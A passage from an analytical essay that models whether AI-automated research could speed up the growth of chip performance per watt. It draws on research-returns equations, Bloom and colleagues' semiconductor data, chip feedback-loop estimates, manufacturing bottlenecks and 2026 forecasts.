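The running time fell from seven hours to less than half a second on the same hardware. The energy saving would be smaller than the speedup, because the fast version uses all the cores. If the computer drew three times as much power with every core busy, energy use would fall by a factor of about 21,000. Even the fastest version reached only about 40% of the processor's peak performance, so it could still run up to about 2.5 times faster.

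This is an extreme case. Python programmers rarely multiply large matrices with simple loops, since free libraries already contain fast routines for this. The example shows how much a careless program can waste, but it can't be used to estimate how much the average program wastes.

AI agents have begun to remove some of this inefficiency. The gains at Klarna and Schrödinger are much larger than AlphaEvolve's gains in Google's own scheduling and training, as one would expect from Leiserson and colleagues' argument, because the software at those two companies has had less attention. AlphaEvolve has been available to all Google Cloud users since July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). But the reported gains are selected successes with specialized programs, so they are weak evidence about ordinary business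 software.

Even if agents write excellent code, two obstacles remain. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic way to score each version, and many programs lack tests thorough enough to show that a faster version still behaves correctly. The savings must also cover the cost of the search. A search that cost $660, as Oliaro and colleagues' failed run did, and halved a program's computing costs would pay for itself within a year only if the program had cost at least $1,320 a year to run. Cheaper agents would make more programs worth improving, but Leiserson and colleagues expected gains from software to be uneven and sporadic, and to shrink as programmers worked through the possible improvements in each program.

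## Models of whether automated research would speed up the trend

A more efficient circuit or kernel moves the efficiency trend up once without making it steeper. To shorten the doubling time, automated research has to keep adding gains that people would not have found in the same time.

### Single gains and faster rates

OpenAI's best result for AMD's GPU circuits was a 14% gain. If the same gain applied to a whole chip's performance per watt, it would equal ln 1.14 ÷ ln 1.4 = 0.39 years of progress at 40% a year, or just under five months. The table shows the effect of further gains of the same size.

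| Gains on top of 40% a year | Doubling time | Total gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 years | 29 times |
| 14% once | 2.1 years | 33 times |
| 14% every two years | 1.7 years | 56 times |
| 14% every year | 1.5 years | 107 times |

The last two rows are harder to achieve than they look because each 14% gain has to come on top of the previous ones. A tool that makes every new chip 14% better than it would otherwise have been provides only the gain in the second row, however many chips it is used on. The 40% also includes gains that human designers already find each year, so if agents take over that work and find the same gains at the same pace, the trend doesn't change.

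*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps optimize an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The paper responds to researchers who say that agents now contribute to frontier research but take only the low-hanging fruit. A robot that clears the lower branches brings in one large harvest, but later harvests depend on how fast its reach improves and how fast new fruit grows. Chip design offers some new opportunities for optimization, since every manufacturing process needs new layouts and every new chip needs new kernels, but human engineers were already taking those opportunities.

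### The standard research model

Economists often describe technological progress with one equation:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level that the technology has reached, here performance per watt. R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the equation to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones and explains the two exponents:

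- λ is the benefit of having more researchers at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.2, each doubling of A cuts the growth that a given effort produces by 13%.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. Steady growth therefore needs steadily growing effort, and the two rates have a simple relationship:

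growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, meaning the number of times A doubles for each doubling of effort. The same ratio applies to cumulative effort, which grows at the same rate as yearly effort when growth is steady.

#### A single jump in effort

Suppose efficiency grows by 40% a year, λ is 1 and β is 0.2, so research effort must double about every ten years to sustain that growth. Suppose also that automation doubles research effort at once, and that effort then grows at its old rate.

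| Time | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Just after | 96% | 1.0 years |
| 10 years later | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 20 years later | 47% | 1.8 years |
| 30 years later | 43% | 1.9 years |

Growth returns to 40% because the researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. But the return is slow, and efficiency ends up 32 times as high as on the old trend, a gain equal to about ten years of progress. When β is small, a temporary speedup can last for decades, so an observer in its first few years could easily mistake it for a permanent one.

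#### Effort that grows with the technology

The result is different if better chips themselves provide more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed supply of power. The number of AI researchers that the power can support is then proportional to operations per joule, so R grows in step with A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is below 1, progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

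With the same values as before and a starting rate of 40% a year, the first doubling takes 1.6 years, the second 0.9 and the third 0.5. After 3.7 years the equation gives infinite efficiency, so it must stop describing reality before then. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the ratio is still 5, but the time to reach infinite efficiency doubles to 7.4 years.

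### The returns to past chip research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of chip density every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then dividing by the wages of college graduates. Their estimate rose 18-fold over 43 years, which is a doubling every 10.3 years. Transistor counts doubled every two years, so each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of output. They express the same result as a β of 0.2, with λ set to 1.

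Bloom and colleagues mention performance per watt as another possible measure of progress but don't use it. Koomey found that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. Dividing the 10.3 years that research effort took to double by 2.6 gives about four doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort.

Both results depend on whose research counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions.

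| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Doubling time of effort | Doublings of transistor count per doubling of effort | Same, for efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share matching each company's semiconductor patents | 8 times | 14.5 years | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Main estimate | 18 times | 10.3 years | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| All research by specialist chip companies, with conglomerates and some newer companies at half weight | 26 times | 9.1 years | 4.6 | 3.5 |
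| Intel alone | 347 times | 5.1 years | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The figures for Intel alone underestimate those for the industry, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and then grew very large. Even so, every figure in the last two columns is at least 2. In the American economy as a whole, a doubling of research effort has brought only about 0.3 doublings of productivity. Semiconductors had the strongest returns of any case for which Bloom and colleagues estimated β.

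The efficiency column is less reliable than the one for transistor counts. It combines the average growth rate of effort from 1971 to 2014 with an efficiency trend that starts in 2000, and effort may have grown at a different rate in the later years. The same research budgets also paid for denser, faster and cheaper chips, so the share of effort that went into saving energy is unknown. The result also depends on which efficiency trend is used. If effort still doubles every 10.3 years, the 1.57-year doubling time for FP16 efficiency in NVIDIA's top GPUs gives returns of 6.6, while the 4.6-year doubling time for TSMC's manufacturing processes gives 2.2.

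The estimated returns are lower for AI software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. By this measure, a feedback loop is more promising in chip research, although the time each round of improvement takes is a disadvantage.

### The chip-technology feedback loop

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a loop in which AI does all the cognitive work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines. The AI designs better chips, and those chips run more and better AI, which works on the next generation of chips. The loop doesn't require the number of factories to grow.

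They compare this with a loop in AI software and a loop in which robots build more chip factories. The percentages are their estimates of the chance that each loop alone could make progress accelerate once AI has fully automated the work. The estimates leave out obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | about 50% |
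| Chip technology | Many months to bring the technology into factories and make enough chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | about 80% |

They put the chance for software and chip technology together at about 75%. They base the 65% for chip technology mainly on history, citing data suggesting that each doubling of all hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar. This fits Bloom and colleagues' figures for transistor counts. They expect lower returns for cognitive work alone, and lower still as chips approach physical limits, but think each doubling of cognitive work will probably still produce more than one doubling of FLOP/s per dollar.

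Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip research later than software research. Experienced engineers pass much of the knowledge on to apprentices at companies that don't develop AI, so AI developers can't easily get it as training data. Chip research also involves more varied tasks, and many of its experiments have to be done physically.

#### How long each round takes

The delay varies within the chip industry. According to Davidson and colleagues, a factory can start printing a new design within weeks, while a better lithography machine is no use until ASML builds it and a chipmaker installs it. But new chips have to become a large share of all chips before they add much research effort. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, which suggests that making as many new chips as already exist would take about a year. An AI company could shorten that by giving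 the first new chips to its researchers.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that these models have neglected the time each round takes, which plays a pivotal role. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a simple version of the chip loop in 1985, in which AI does the research and each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 2 years, speed becomes infinite within 4 years. Forethought points out that this works only if the time for one round shrinks toward zero. If a round can't take less than some fixed time, progress can still accelerate, but only if each round brings a larger gain than the last.

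The next table adds such a delay to the earlier example, in which λ is 1, β is 0.2 and AI does all the research. The AI researchers now wait one or two years before they can use the chips they design. The figures are multiples of today's performance per watt.

| Years from now | Steady 40% a year | Two-year rounds | One-year rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
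| 6 | 7.5 | 39 | 4,400 |

For the first two years, the loop makes almost no difference. The figure of 4,400 is far above the estimated limit for CMOS chips, so the example can't be right at that point even if its assumptions hold. The example more usefully shows that one extra year per round changes the sixth-year result by a factor of more than 100, yet the data used to estimate λ and β contain no information about that delay.

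### Objections and replies

#### Returns near the limits

Past returns may not continue. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) reports that the cost per transistor followed Moore's law fairly well from 2004 to 2012, then started to level off. Slower efficiency growth after 2000 also lowered the returns, from about 6.6 at the old doubling time of 1.57 years to about 4.

Davidson and colleagues can reply that the returns could fall a long way before dropping below 1. If research effort keeps doubling every 10.3 years, that would happen only when efficiency takes more than 10.3 years to double. Even NVIDIA's slow progress in FP16 between the H100 and the B300, a doubling time of 5.4 years, would put the returns at 1.9. However, AI research spending has surely made effort grow faster than its historical rate in recent years, which would lower that number. And if little room remains below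 the limit, acceleration would mainly make progress end sooner. Rubin is about 310-fold below the estimated limit for CMOS, which leaves room for about eight doublings.

#### Dollars and joules

The five doublings that Davidson and colleagues cite are in operations per dollar. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs only about a tenth as much as the chip. Halving the chip's energy use at the same price and speed would double operations per joule but raise operations per dollar by only 5%. A research group with a fixed budget would therefore gain little, while one with a fixed power supply could run twice as many AI researchers.

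The 65% estimate therefore doesn't transfer directly to performance per watt. Cheaper manufacturing could speed up progress in cost while efficiency continued on its old trend. The opposite could also happen, since TSMC still promises lower power from each new process even though the cost per transistor has leveled off. A shortage of power would bring the two measures closer together, because companies would pay more for efficient chips.

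#### Experiments that need factories

Research budgets pay for equipment and test chips as well as people. A simple way to include both is

R = C^s × E^(1 − s)

where C is cognitive work, E is physical experiments and s is the importance of cognitive work. If AI increases only C, the returns to research shrink from λ/β to s × λ/β. With returns of 4, progress still accelerates if s is more than 25%. With the returns of 2.2 for manufacturing alone, s must be more than 45%.

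This formula favors the loop by assuming that more thinking can make up for fewer experiments without limit. An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory disputes this assumption in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. A wafer goes through thousands of steps and can take months to finish. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and existing simulations don't fully capture such interactions. For the most advanced chips, finding and fixing these defects has taken one to two years. AI could analyze each failure much faster, but it would still have to wait for the next wafers.

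The engineer estimates that if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed and capable robots existed, output of the most advanced chips would grow by 17–18% a year instead of 14% over the next two to three years. The engineer calls this a guess, and it concerns the number of chips rather than their efficiency. The account of factory delays is more relevant to performance per watt, because a process for making more efficient chips goes through the same tests. The engineer says the conclusion would change if a simulation could predict defects accurately enough to avoid running physical wafers.

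Chip designers depend on wafers much less because they can test most of their work in software, so agents could produce designs such as Redwood and Frostbite before anyone had manufactured them. For the same reason, the chip-technology loop would probably start with design, and its early gains would have to come from better use of existing processes.

#### Too many researchers at once

The research model also gives implausible results when effort grows very quickly. With returns of 4, efficiency doubles four times for each doubling of effort. If AI companies doubled the computing they use for chip research every year, performance per watt would eventually rise 16-fold a year, and at that rate it would close the 310-fold gap to the CMOS limit in about two years. Bloom and colleagues' data come from an industry that took ten years to double its effort, so they are a poor guide to growth this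 fast.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that the standard model assumes any number of researchers can divide the work among themselves. Trammell gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test more ideas at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

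Trammell concludes that the outcome depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the standard model holds. If they improve more slowly, progress may accelerate less. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation "may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely." In that last case, the doubling time for performance per watt would shorten and then stay constant.

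### What manufacturing allows

Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

A simple model assumes that efficiency grows by 40% a year and that design and manufacturing each supply half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Each therefore contributes about 18% a year, since 1.18 × 1.18 ≈ 1.4. This split is realistic, because TSMC's planned power savings would double efficiency about every 4.6 years, accounting for 45% of the trend. The model then assumes that AI makes design ten times faster and leaves manufacturing unchanged.

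| How design depends on manufacturing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Design never runs out of ideas and doesn't need new processes | 536% | 4.5 months |
| Each generation needs a design stage and then an equally long manufacturing stage | 84% | 1.1 years |
| Each process leaves room for only a fixed gain from design | 40%, after one early gain | 2.1 years |

In the first case, design contributes ten times as much as before on the logarithmic scale, and manufacturing adds its usual 18%. In the second case, one generation takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 times as long as before, so progress is 1.8 times as fast. Making design a hundred times faster would add little more, because even instant design would only double the original speed. In the third case, designers reach the best use of each process sooner and then wait for the next one.

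NVIDIA's history includes both extremes. Tensor cores brought a sixfold gain in one year, but over the next five years design added only about 10% beyond the gains from better manufacturing. The 10% understates NVIDIA's work, but it suggests that most years are closer to the second or third case. To produce the first, AI would have to keep inventing new kinds of hardware as valuable as tensor cores, because improving existing circuits would not be enough.

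Slow manufacturing would matter less if AI sped it up as well. Davidson and colleagues expect the feedback loops with short delays to start first and produce better AI, which would then shorten the longer delays. That is plausible for tasks such as scheduling or analyzing defects, but less so for steps in which the chemistry or the machine limits the speed.

### Forecasts and disagreements in 2026

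Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give the most optimistic recent forecast in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model several research sectors in which progress in one, such as software, speeds up research in others, such as hardware. Higher economic output also funds more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. They find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough.

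That forecast is for the whole system and doesn't give a rate for performance per watt. Growth could accelerate through software while chips improved at their usual pace. The forecast also rests on a simulation fitted to recent AI trends, so it can't show whether chip factories would keep up.

Jim Shiely of Siemens EDA also sees acceleration. In *Manufacturing Intelligence*, an article about AI in chip factories, Shiely writes that the industry "is beginning to resemble a self-reinforcing acceleration loop". Siemens EDA sells software to that industry, and Shiely's claim rests on an analogy with Moore's law rather than a measurement of how fast chips are improving.

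Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, are more cautious about hardware. They take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but focus on one driven by software alone, because hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. They also point out that chip design has long had a feedback loop, in which better chips power better design tools. The historical trend already includes that loop, and it produced steady growth rather than acceleration. Writing about AI research in general, they argue that the difference now may be the share of the work that AI does.

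The two papers, both co-written by Tom Davidson, are compatible, because the chip loop could eventually accelerate even if software changed first. The forecasts for software are more specific. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that automation would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten years. If three years of progress in chips also fitted into one, the doubling time at 40% a year would fall from 2.1 years to about eight months. In the calculation above, faster design could achieve that only if it did not have to wait for new manufacturing processes.

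Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by 2030 the physical parts of research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. It adds that companies will then have a strong incentive to remove the physical bottlenecks. Progress in chips would depend on both the digital and physical parts, since chip design is mostly digital and manufacturing is mostly physical.

Little direct evidence exists to settle these disagreements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves modeling software, hardware and data as separate research sectors to future work. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents stop helping. Chip designers could run a similar test by asking agents to reduce the power of one block, on one manufacturing process, at a fixed speed and area. If ten times as many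 agents soon reached the same result as the smaller group and then stopped improving, the limit would be the manufacturing process rather than the number of designers.
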